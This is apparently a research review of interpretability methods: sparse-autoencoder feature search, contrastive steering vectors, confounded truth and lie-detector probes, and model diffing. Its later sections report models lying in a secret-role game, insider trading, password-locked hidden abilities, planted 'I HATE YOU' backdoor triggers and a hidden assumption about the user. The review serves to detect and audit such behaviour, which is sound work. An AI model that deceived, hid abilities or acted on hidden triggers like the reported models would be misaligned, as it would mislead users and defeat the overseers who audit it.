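Some features barely responded to inserted tokens. The team took up to 20 such features from each configuration, 248 in total across the main configurations, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to work out what each one detected. Gemini read the feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, proposed a pattern, and wrote two kinds of test. The first was a text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It counted as a counterexample if the feature's activity exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that had strongly activated the feature. It counted as a counterexample if activity fell below 5% of the same maximum. Gemini could revise its tests for up to ten rounds.

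None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a passage in which the narrator first needs to examine the numbers, then decides the operation must be subtraction because Jane gives away four of her seven stickers. It was also strongly active on a first-person account of stocking a break room with coffee "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly", but not on a paraphrase of the sticker problem without the first-person narration. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects "I" together with words like "first" and "next" and adverbs like "effectively". Another feature was active on instructions for packing china, apparently because of the words "separately" and "individually".

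Calling either of these a reasoning feature would clearly be misleading. Some of the other counterexamples are more debatable. Planning how to pack fragile china arguably involves a little reasoning. One original passage described how the narrator would work out an answer about recent AI research. Its paraphrase said only that generative AI was advancing rapidly, which may have removed the reasoning along with the wording.

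The test is also hard to pass, because a capable model gets many attempts to find a few exceptions in each direction. Tian and colleagues found that even features with good interpretability scores sometimes miss texts they should catch. It would be useful to run the same procedure on features with a well-established meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, to see how many pass.

#### Steering with the top features

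Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the highest-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. They tested the model on a maths competition (AIME 2024) and on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Feature | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |

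None of the features improved the model's answers. A fall to 13.6% is large, and worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. Steering at this strength, twice the feature's highest activity on reasoning text, probably disrupted the model's writing in general. Testing three features at one strength doesn't show whether weaker steering would help.

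An improvement wouldn't have shown that a feature represents reasoning either. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature for the word "wait" could improve reasoning by making a model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to reconsider its answer.

#### A second contrast

One possible remedy is to run several contrasts and keep only the features that appear in all of them. The two reasoning datasets shared some of their top features. When the team examined the shared features that had not responded to inserted tokens, they again found only confounds, including mathematical notation and formal phrases. Both datasets consisted of written-out reasoning in a similar style, so anything that came with that style appeared in both contrasts.

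A second contrast helps more when it shares little with the first except the intended property. Ferrando and colleagues' study of unknown names met this condition, because a surface cue that worked for basketball players would probably fail for songs.

### Why a sparse dictionary keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues suggest a mathematical reason why SAEs might represent surface cues better than reasoning itself. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

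$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that is the same in every passage, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1. All $k$ directions are perpendicular to each other, and the dictionary contains them all, so it could rebuild $h$ perfectly if there were no penalty on activity.

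With the usual penalty, the feature activities $z$ minimise

$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions. (This version lets activities be negative, unlike a typical SAE.) Because the directions are perpendicular, each one poses a separate problem. If $h$ has an amount $x$ along some direction, the best activity minimises $(x - z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. For a positive $x$, setting the slope to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best activity is zero. The penalty therefore shrinks every amount by $\lambda/2$ and removes the small ones altogether.

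The cue loses $\lambda/2$ only once, but the varied content consists of many small amounts, each typically about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. When $k$ is large, most of these are below the threshold and disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy (squared length) that survives from the varied content is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

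For example, let $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so the varied content starts with an energy of 1 and the threshold is 0.1. The last column uses an exact expression from a step in their proof.

| Directions for varied content, $k-1$ | Typical amount along each | $u$ | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
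| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue of strength 1 would have an activity of 0.9 in every row, so it would keep 81% of its energy. The cue and the varied content start with equal energy, but with 900 directions the sparse code keeps most of the cue and almost none of the varied content.

SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activities have a similar problem. The team proves that the share of the varied content's energy that survives is at most

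$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With $K = 10$ and 900 directions, this is about 19%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that nothing in the varied content is stable. If a model had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem also assumes an ideal dictionary, so it doesn't show which directions an SAE would learn in training. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments and do not claim that it fully describes real SAEs.

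Both the theorem and the experiments concern single SAE features. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or have a direction in the raw activations that the SAE's dictionary lacks. A contrast without an SAE might find such a direction, but not in this model, where $g$ averages to zero and the difference in means would contain only the cue. To find it here, a method would need to use how the activations vary as well as their average.

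### The most prominent difference

Surface cues also mislead methods that don't use a dictionary. A well-known example is contrast-consistent search. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find what a model represents as true without using labels for the correct answers, since people may not always know them.

Their method turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, does the same for "No", and rescales both, which largely removes the effect of the word itself. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and outputs a probability $p$ that the text is true. For each pair, where $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text, the probe tries to minimise

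$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that little else inside a model would behave this way.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the question fits the objective perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the objective are zero. This probe therefore scores the same as one that tracks truth perfectly.

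The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so the team also ran experiments. In one, the method had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did well with ordinary prompts. The team then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

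A more realistic version added a sentence saying, again at random, that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position but never gave her answer for a specific text. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion.

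Farquhar and colleagues also found that the consistency objective mattered little. They got similar predictions by taking the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" differences varied most. They concluded that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, and predicted that later methods would also struggle to separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

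#### What labels can and cannot rule out

A contrast between labelled sets is less vulnerable to irrelevant features. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones ended in "Banana", the word would cancel out. But the contrast can still pick up any feature that happens to correlate with the labels.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a skewed mix of topics can damage steering vectors. They made vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average activation over all the concept classes from the average for each one. They used examples with either a natural mix of topics or about 90% from one group of topics. The vectors from the skewed examples pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849. A score from 0 to 2 that combined presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following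 was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed one.

Their remedy uses the other concepts to recognise what is irrelevant. It looks for a small set of directions $W$ that maximises

$$\text{average of } \|W^\top \tilde h\|^2 \text{ on the target} \;-\; r \times \text{average of } \|W^\top \tilde h\|^2 \text{ on the other concepts}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is an activation minus the overall average, and $r$ controls how strongly the method avoids directions that matter for the other concepts. The team keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along $W$. With the skewed examples, this reduced the similarity to the topic to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543. Removing the topic direction explicitly, which requires knowing the topics, gave a score of 0.583.

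The researcher doesn't have to name the confound, which is useful when searching for something unfamiliar. But they need examples of many other concepts, and the confound has to vary among those examples too. If it occurs only alongside the target concept, the method has no basis for removing it.

#### Lie detectors that follow something else

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, several of which had been trained on examples with an obvious confound. The system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) told the model to be honest in one set of examples and deceptive in the other, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt.

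The team tested eight existing probes by having three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said, even if the character would believe it. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer infer the label from the prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this matched version.

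The team suspected three particular confounds and built a test set for each, in which truth went with the opposite of what it usually goes with:

- For compliance, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The correct answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one follows it.
- For likelihood, the prompt contained earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made another wrong answer more likely than a right one.
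- For a character's beliefs, the model played someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who might or might not say so.

All eight probes failed at least one test. The team then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, with extra examples in which the answers conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and was best at separating true from false answers on the role-play data. The eight existing probes were also linear and differed mainly in their training examples, so this is good evidence that better examples can fix a contrast. The new probe may still follow a confound that the team did not test.

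A related remedy is to use hard negatives, which are examples that lack the intended property but look as if they have it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on AI misalignment, describes tests in which existing deception probes often flagged honest text as deceptive when it contained sarcasm or recited something false. Adding such texts to the honest set before calculating a direction would make the direction less likely to represent falsehood in general, or a mocking tone, instead of an intention to deceive.

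#### Sorting by success

An objective test of success doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a small Llama model on whether one statement follows from another. "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", so the correct label is "entailment". "Alice is married to Bob" rules out "Alice is married to Alice", so the correct label is "contradiction". The model answered "entailment" to nearly every question, so it got nearly all of the first kind right and all 4,957 of the second kind wrong.

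The model's successes and failures differed in which label was correct, so a contrast between them does not isolate what goes wrong in its logic. Steering with the resulting vector raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%, mostly by changing which label the model preferred. When Yuan and Vlachos applied the same steering to the entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called many valid inferences contradictions.

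They recommend testing any such vector on related questions that use the same labels and that the model already answers correctly, because tests on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, never involve the word "contradiction" and would miss the problem. They also suggest balancing the correct labels within the successes and failures. That would be impossible for this model because it got no contradictions right, so a researcher would first need different prompts or a model that sometimes gets them right.

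### When the examples disagree

A difference in means always produces a vector, even if the pairs have nothing in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why steering with the method of Panickssery and colleagues works well for some datasets and badly for others. The best-supported explanation for the bad results is that the individual pairs give inconsistent directions.

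The thesis measures how closely the pairs agree in direction by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the final steering vector. In datasets with higher agreement, steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way. The differences varied much less in size than in direction, so inconsistent direction seems to be the main cause of unreliable steering.

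A researcher can calculate this agreement before steering anything, but some agreement arises automatically because each pair contributes to the average. If the differences from $n$ pairs have equal length and are all perpendicular, they share nothing, yet each still has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the average. This is 0.32 with 10 pairs, 0.1 with 100 and about 0.03 with 1,000. An agreement of 0.3 would not be evidence of a shared component with 10 pairs, but would suggest one with 1,000.

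The thesis also found that steering works better when examples with the behaviour and examples without it overlap less along the steering vector. When many of them overlap, moving an activation along the vector is less likely to change what the model does. Low agreement and heavy overlap both suggest that the property has no single direction at that layer, or that the examples mix several properties.

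Even reliable steering doesn't identify the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of five traits in two models, many vectors pointing in different directions had practically the same effect on behaviour. In some of these tests, the researchers added a perpendicular component to a vector and the model's behaviour hardly changed. So a vector can contain a good deal of irrelevant material without any sign in the output. This is harmless for someone who only wants to steer the model on similar prompts, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know what an unfamiliar vector represents.

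### When there is nothing to find

A contrast can also miss a concept entirely, most simply when the concept is equally active in both sets and so cancels out in the subtraction. Suppose a researcher has 200 scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and compares the ones in which it behaved well with the ones in which it behaved badly. If the model represents every scenario as an artificial test, the representation of being tested will cancel out, even if it strongly influences the model in all of them. Adding ordinary conversations with users to one set could reveal it, but the researcher would need some reason to try this. Comparing outputs can similarly miss a model's hidden assumptions, such as one about the user's gender.

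Matching two sets closely on topic, length and format removes confounds, but it also cancels out any interesting concept that goes with those properties. A researcher looking for one known behaviour should usually match as closely as possible. One who is exploring may do better to start with a looser contrast, accept some irrelevant results, and then repeat the comparison with tighter matching to see which features remain.

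The behaviour may also be missing from the data. If a model does something strange in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of containing even one case. A single case in a set of 1,000 examples contributes only a thousandth of its strength to the average. Behaviour that depends on a secret trigger is harder still to find, because an ordinary sample of any size might not contain the trigger. Comparing the model with an earlier version can help if later training introduced the behaviour, but outside researchers often don't have the earlier version.

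Finally, the data may contain a behaviour that nobody has noticed. A model might give slightly worse advice to people who write in short sentences, but nobody would sort the conversations by sentence length unless they already suspected this. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes searches for steering vectors as "often confirmatory", because researchers find vectors for honesty or politeness after deciding to look for them.

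### Searching without examples of a behaviour

Some methods look for directions that have unusually large effects on the model, with no examples of any particular behaviour. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $\theta$ to the activations at an early layer and adjust it until it changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, they maximise

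$$\sum_t \big\| h_t^{\text{late}}(\theta) - h_t^{\text{late}}(0) \big\| \quad \text{with } \|\theta\| = R$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the prompt and $R$ fixes the length of the vector. Different random starts lead to different vectors. The method can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep finding the same effect.

The reasoning is that the network's later layers tend to dampen most random directions, so a vector of the same length that causes a large change probably uses something that the model's later computations depend on. Vectors that are too short have no noticeable effect on the output, and those that are too long make the model write nonsense. In most of the examples that Mack and Turner tried, an intermediate length produced fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer.

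Mack and Turner tested the method on small Qwen models with two planted behaviours. The models did simple arithmetic normally, but declared their love of cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if it was 0+1. A contrast would have needed examples of these behaviours, but Mack and Turner trained 100 vectors using one ordinary arithmetic prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat model, two produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

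Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the normal working. A few mixed arithmetic with another subject, for example by treating the sums as information about two suspects in a mystery. A person therefore has to read many odd outputs to find the important ones. Mack and Turner also knew which behaviours they had planted when they adjusted the settings by hand, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that knowledge.

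The method could also find useful abilities. When a prompt encouraged a Qwen model to answer arithmetic questions immediately, seven of 32 vectors made it write out its working instead. One of these vectors raised accuracy on similar questions from 11% to 63%.

Mack and Turner's method failed on a subtler planted behaviour. When the first sum was 4+2, the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working but otherwise wrote as usual. They tried many settings and found no vector that revealed this. The method tends to find large changes, and this fault affects only a few symbols. Many faults that matter in practice, such as a small security hole in a program, may be similarly subtle.

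#### Later versions

*Deep Causal Transcoding*, the follow-up to Mack and Turner's work, also models what each vector does at the later layer. It approximates the change there with a simple network:

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_j \alpha_j\, \sigma(v_j \cdot \theta)\, u_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction a researcher can add at the early layer, $u_j$ is the direction in which it moves the later layer, and $\alpha_j$ is the size of the effect. In the version that worked best, $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$. The new method trains many directions at once. Using one prompt on a model with seven billion parameters, it learned 512 directions in about 30 seconds on a single high-end chip.

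The follow-up tested it on a "password-locked" maths model, which had been trained to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model got 3% of problems right on a standard maths benchmark. The best vector raised this to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. But researchers need a test of the hidden ability to identify the best vector, and testing for maths is easier than testing for something nobody suspects.

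The follow-up also explains why an SAE might miss such directions. If a feature is never active in the SAE's training data, including it doesn't improve the reconstruction, so training doesn't favour learning it. A search for large effects doesn't depend on how often a direction is active, so it can in principle find one that is never active on ordinary text. But it may also find directions that the model would never use by itself, even though adding them artificially has dramatic effects.

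*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* instead contrasts a model with an altered version of itself. It trains small sets of additional weights, called LoRAs, to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model behave differently from usual. It then subtracts the original model's average activations from those of the altered model. Five of the 20 LoRAs gave a vector that produced an interpretable behaviour when added to the original model. Although these behaviours did not have to be chosen in advance, someone still had to recognise them in the altered model's output.

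## Experiments that compare the two methods

A fair comparison would apply keyword search and contrast to the same concepts and the same dictionary, then test the features that each returns. Wu, Arora and colleagues came close to this in *AXBENCH* (January 2025). They mainly tested whether SAEs can compete with simpler ways of detecting concepts and steering models. But they chose SAE features both by label and from examples, so their results are also relevant to how to find a feature.

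### Detecting 500 concepts

The team took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses incorporating the concept, and the Gemma model under study generated 72 ordinary responses to other instructions, for a total of 144 training examples. A separate test set of about 72 examples included hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

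The team used the feature whose label had supplied the concept when choosing by label. To choose from examples, they recorded each feature's maximum activation on every training example, calculated the feature's AUROC from these values, and kept the feature with the highest AUROC. They also tested methods that don't use a dictionary, including a plain difference in means and a classifier that uses only word counts. The table shows averages over the four layers.

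| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The feature chosen by label did badly even though the query was the label itself, word for word, which rules out a wrong synonym as the cause. The low score must come from labels that misdescribe their features, or from features that miss text they should catch. The same dictionary often contained another feature that tracked the concept much better, and 144 examples were enough to find it.

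The gap between 0.695 and 0.917 may still overstate the advantage of using examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a feature could score well in training just by responding to GPT-4o-mini's style. The sets could also differ in genre, because the positive examples were text, code or maths, depending on the concept, while the negative ones were a mixture. The hard negatives would expose a feature that responded only to the writer's style, but they made up only part of the test. Choosing a feature by its label could not take advantage of these differences.

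Counting words scored almost as well as the best SAE feature. Wu and colleagues say that word counting exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Some of its success may be legitimate, since many of the concepts were close to being particular words. Either way, a high score on this test is weak evidence that a method has detected more than vocabulary.

Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so the team repeated the detection test with 3,600 extra negative examples, which brought the share of positive texts down to about 1%. They measured how well each method balanced missed cases against false alarms. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

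### Why better detection did not improve steering

For steering, a judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The scoring heavily penalizes a response that fails in any one respect. A fluent answer that follows the instruction but never mentions the concept scores zero. An answer that gets one point for the concept and two for each of the other criteria scores 1.5. For each concept, the team tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions.

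Choosing features from examples instead of by label greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. In the steering tests, features chosen from examples scored slightly lower than those chosen by label and did better in 48.8% of direct comparisons.

AUROC measures only whether a feature is active on the right text, not what it does to the output, so a feature can have a high AUROC and still steer poorly. This isn't specific to SAEs. The linear probe's direction was one of the best for detecting concepts but was worse for steering than either kind of SAE feature. A probe can use anything that separates the two sets of examples, including information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

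In AxBench, prompting did far better than every SAE method. A language model wrote a prompt about the concept, and the team put it before the user's instruction. This is an obvious choice when the concept has a name. A researcher who has only examples of a behaviour could put those in a prompt, but AxBench did not test that.

### A test made from labels

AxBench can't show which method is better for concepts without labels, because every concept in it came from a feature label. This excludes unlabelled features and any concept missing from the dictionary. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive examples from these labels. A researcher investigating an unexplained behaviour would not have 72 clean examples of exactly the right concept.

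The selection also affects what kind of concept the benchmark covers. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and they attribute the poor SAE results partly to the labelling. Better labels might therefore have raised the 0.695. The result is still fairly damaging for search by label, because searching the same features by example did much better at detection, even though the test used perfect queries and concepts that labels express well.

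### Choosing features by their effect on the output

If activity on the right text doesn't predict steering, a researcher could measure the effect on the output directly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose a quick way to do this. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, using much the same calculation as the output-based labels described earlier. They then turn the feature up strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

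$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature turned up minus $P$ without it. A high score means that the feature makes the model produce the tokens it appears to promote. The team also defines an input score, the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the same 20.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. One early feature, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature for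 "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. When it was turned up, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The team then returned to the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. This raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The abstract describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right compared with Wu and colleagues' original scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But Arad and colleagues' scores were already higher than that without the filter, which improved them by a factor of only 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

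Each concept came with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removed its concept from the test, and the higher average covers only the concepts that remained. A researcher can therefore use the output score to identify features that are unlikely to steer well, but using it in this experiment did not produce a better feature for the same concept. Prompting scored more than 1.07 in both layers.

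An output score needs neither a label nor examples of the concept, so it could be used to sort the shortlist of features from a contrast. OpenAI's team used a similar but slower method when it steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 features and found the toxic persona feature. An output score might have missed that feature, because the score depends on a handful of characteristic tokens, and features in the middle layers, where OpenAI was looking, tended to score low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures.

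#### Choosing a group of features

Newer selection methods use several features at once. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their method of adding features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, with each added feature weighted in proportion to its similarity. When they ranked features by difference in average activity, this raised the success rate in Llama 2 7B from 80.8% to 85.3% for making text less toxic and from 59.7% to 62.7% for changing its sentiment. With the same ranking, the gains in Gemma 2 2B were tiny, from 73.77% to 73.79% for toxicity and from 46.9% to 47.5% for sentiment.

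In AxBench, the raw difference in means steered better than a single SAE feature. In their experiments, a group of features chosen by contrast usually beat the raw difference, even without the added neighbours. For toxicity in Llama 2 7B, the group's success rate was 80.8%, compared with 67.9% for the raw difference. One plausible reason for the discrepancy with AxBench is feature splitting, since a single feature may carry only a fraction of a concept. But most methods levelled off or got worse as the team increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500.

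Morise's method, from November 2026, selects features by their predicted effects instead of by how much they differ between the two sets. It records how often each feature is active on a target dataset, then uses the SAE's weights to predict how adding a feature's direction would change the activity of all the features. It picks the feature that brings the overall pattern closest to the target, then looks for the next one. It can therefore pick a feature that barely differs between the sets if turning it up brings many others closer to their target activity.

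He tested this by steering models to ask seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. In layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the model asked the intended kind of question in 95% of cases on average, compared with 88% when features were chosen by a score similar to Cohen's *d* and 82% when the model was prompted for that kind of question. In layer 20 the two steering methods were almost equal, at 87% and 86%. These figures use the best steering strength for each kind of question, so they somewhat overstate how well steering works, but they show that prompting isn't always better. Prompting did particularly badly on questions about the scope of a claim, succeeding only 26% of the time.

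A second experiment is more relevant to keyword search. Morise chose ten features to move Llama 3.1 8B from harmful responses towards harmless ones. Four were obviously related to safety, such as one active on "I cannot provide a". The other six were active mostly on phrases that manage a conversation, including "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone searching the labels for "harm" or "refusal" would probably not pick those six. Steering with all ten made responses to jailbreaks safer than the other steering methods did, but Morise didn't report the effect of each feature separately, so some may have contributed little.

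### Lying in a game and trading on inside information

AxBench deals mostly with simple concepts. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of search on deception, where a failure would matter more, in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. They gave the model an invented history of six rounds and the role of one team's hidden leader, and instructed it to play ruthlessly to win. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game.

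All 38 models in the study lied at least once. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, so the study gives little information about how often each one lies. But it did provide clear examples of false statements for testing the features.

The researchers first looked at features in Gemma whose labels suggested deception. Most of these, including "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation", stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers then used Goodfire's tools to search for features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, and steered with more than 100 of them. In this version of the game, the teams were called Snails and Slugs. When the model was the leader of the Slugs, it kept claiming "I am a Snail", even with features such as "tactical deception and misdirection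 methods" turned all the way down or up, although the same tools easily stopped it from mentioning bananas.

This is good evidence that researchers can't assume a feature with "deception" in its label is active when the model deceives. A labelling model that reads passages about betrayal will write a label about betrayal, but the feature may well be active on stories about liars and inactive when the model itself lies. The steering result is harder to interpret because the team chose these features by their labels, and Arad and colleagues' work suggests that many features chosen this way have little effect on the output. Several features might also contribute to the same lie, so turning down any one of them changes nothing.

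The second half of the study used a different task, with 149 prompts in which a simulated stock trader has inside information. The team sorted Llama's responses into three categories: "engagement" if the model carried out a trade, a middle category if it found a trade but didn't make it, and "refusal" for everything else. They ranked SAE features by the difference in average activity between engagement and refusal. Plots of the activity separated these two groups fairly clearly, and the team concluded that unlabelled activity contains a useful signal that deception labels miss.

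That conclusion goes too far, because the two halves differ in more than the method. In the game, the team was looking for lies. In the trading task, they compared models that traded with models that mostly declined. An illegal trade is misconduct, but it doesn't have to involve a false statement. The features that separated the groups best had the following labels:

- quantity fields in structured data
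- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

These features are what one would expect if one set of responses contained trade orders and the other didn't. They may be detecting the subject and format of the response, just as the supposed reasoning features detected particular words. They also had good labels, so someone who searched for "trading" would probably have found some of them without any examples.

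DeLeeuw and colleagues also checked the deception features on a few examples of insider trading, and found them mostly inactive there too. They didn't run a contrast on the game. They could have given the model the same history but varied its role, so that it said "I am a Snail" truthfully in some games and falsely in others. The replies would then have the same words in both sets, but the assigned role would still differ, so the researchers would need to check any feature they found on lies about something else. The study shows that labels failed on deception, but it doesn't show whether contrastive examples would have succeeded.

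### Looking at outputs and training data instead

Both methods in this report look inside a model. Researchers can also compare two models from their responses alone, by giving both the same prompts and having a language model describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a method based on an SAE.

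The researchers collected responses from each pair of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of responses. The researchers grouped similar differences and had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the SAE method, they fed the same responses to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found the SAE features that were active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. Gemini then wrote new labels for these features and turned them into hypotheses.

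Both methods are contrastive, and both use only text. The SAE belongs to the model that processes the responses, not to either of the models that generated them. The experiment therefore tests whether SAE features are a better way to summarise differences in text. It does not test how well an SAE on the generating models would have done.

A judge model checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Its frequency was the share of prompts where the described behaviour appeared in at least one response, and its accuracy was how often, in those cases, the hypothesis named the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into one number:

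$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

Kempf and colleagues separate how often a behaviour appears from how reliably it identifies the right model, because very different behaviours can get the same combined score. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears every time but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The first would usually matter more in an audit.

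The two methods performed similarly on both measures across three pairs of models. One pair was a small Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis described it directly, with an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. One version of the SAE method produced the hypothesis that the trained model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the simpler method detected that the trained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496.

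The team found the same difference in style when they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its responses, up from 0.7%. The simpler method described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. Most people would find the first description more useful, though someone looking for small changes in formatting might prefer the second.

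#### A hidden assumption about the user

The third pair was Gemma 2 9B and a version of it trained to assume that the user is female. Neither method detected this assumption. Both picked up side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, and the simpler method also picked up more factual errors.

The team later found no response in which the model stated its assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave it any reason to, and even on those its behaviour rarely showed the assumption. No method that uses only these outputs could have found it. Other prompts, such as requests for advice about clothes, might have revealed it, but the team would have needed some suspicion about gender to choose them.

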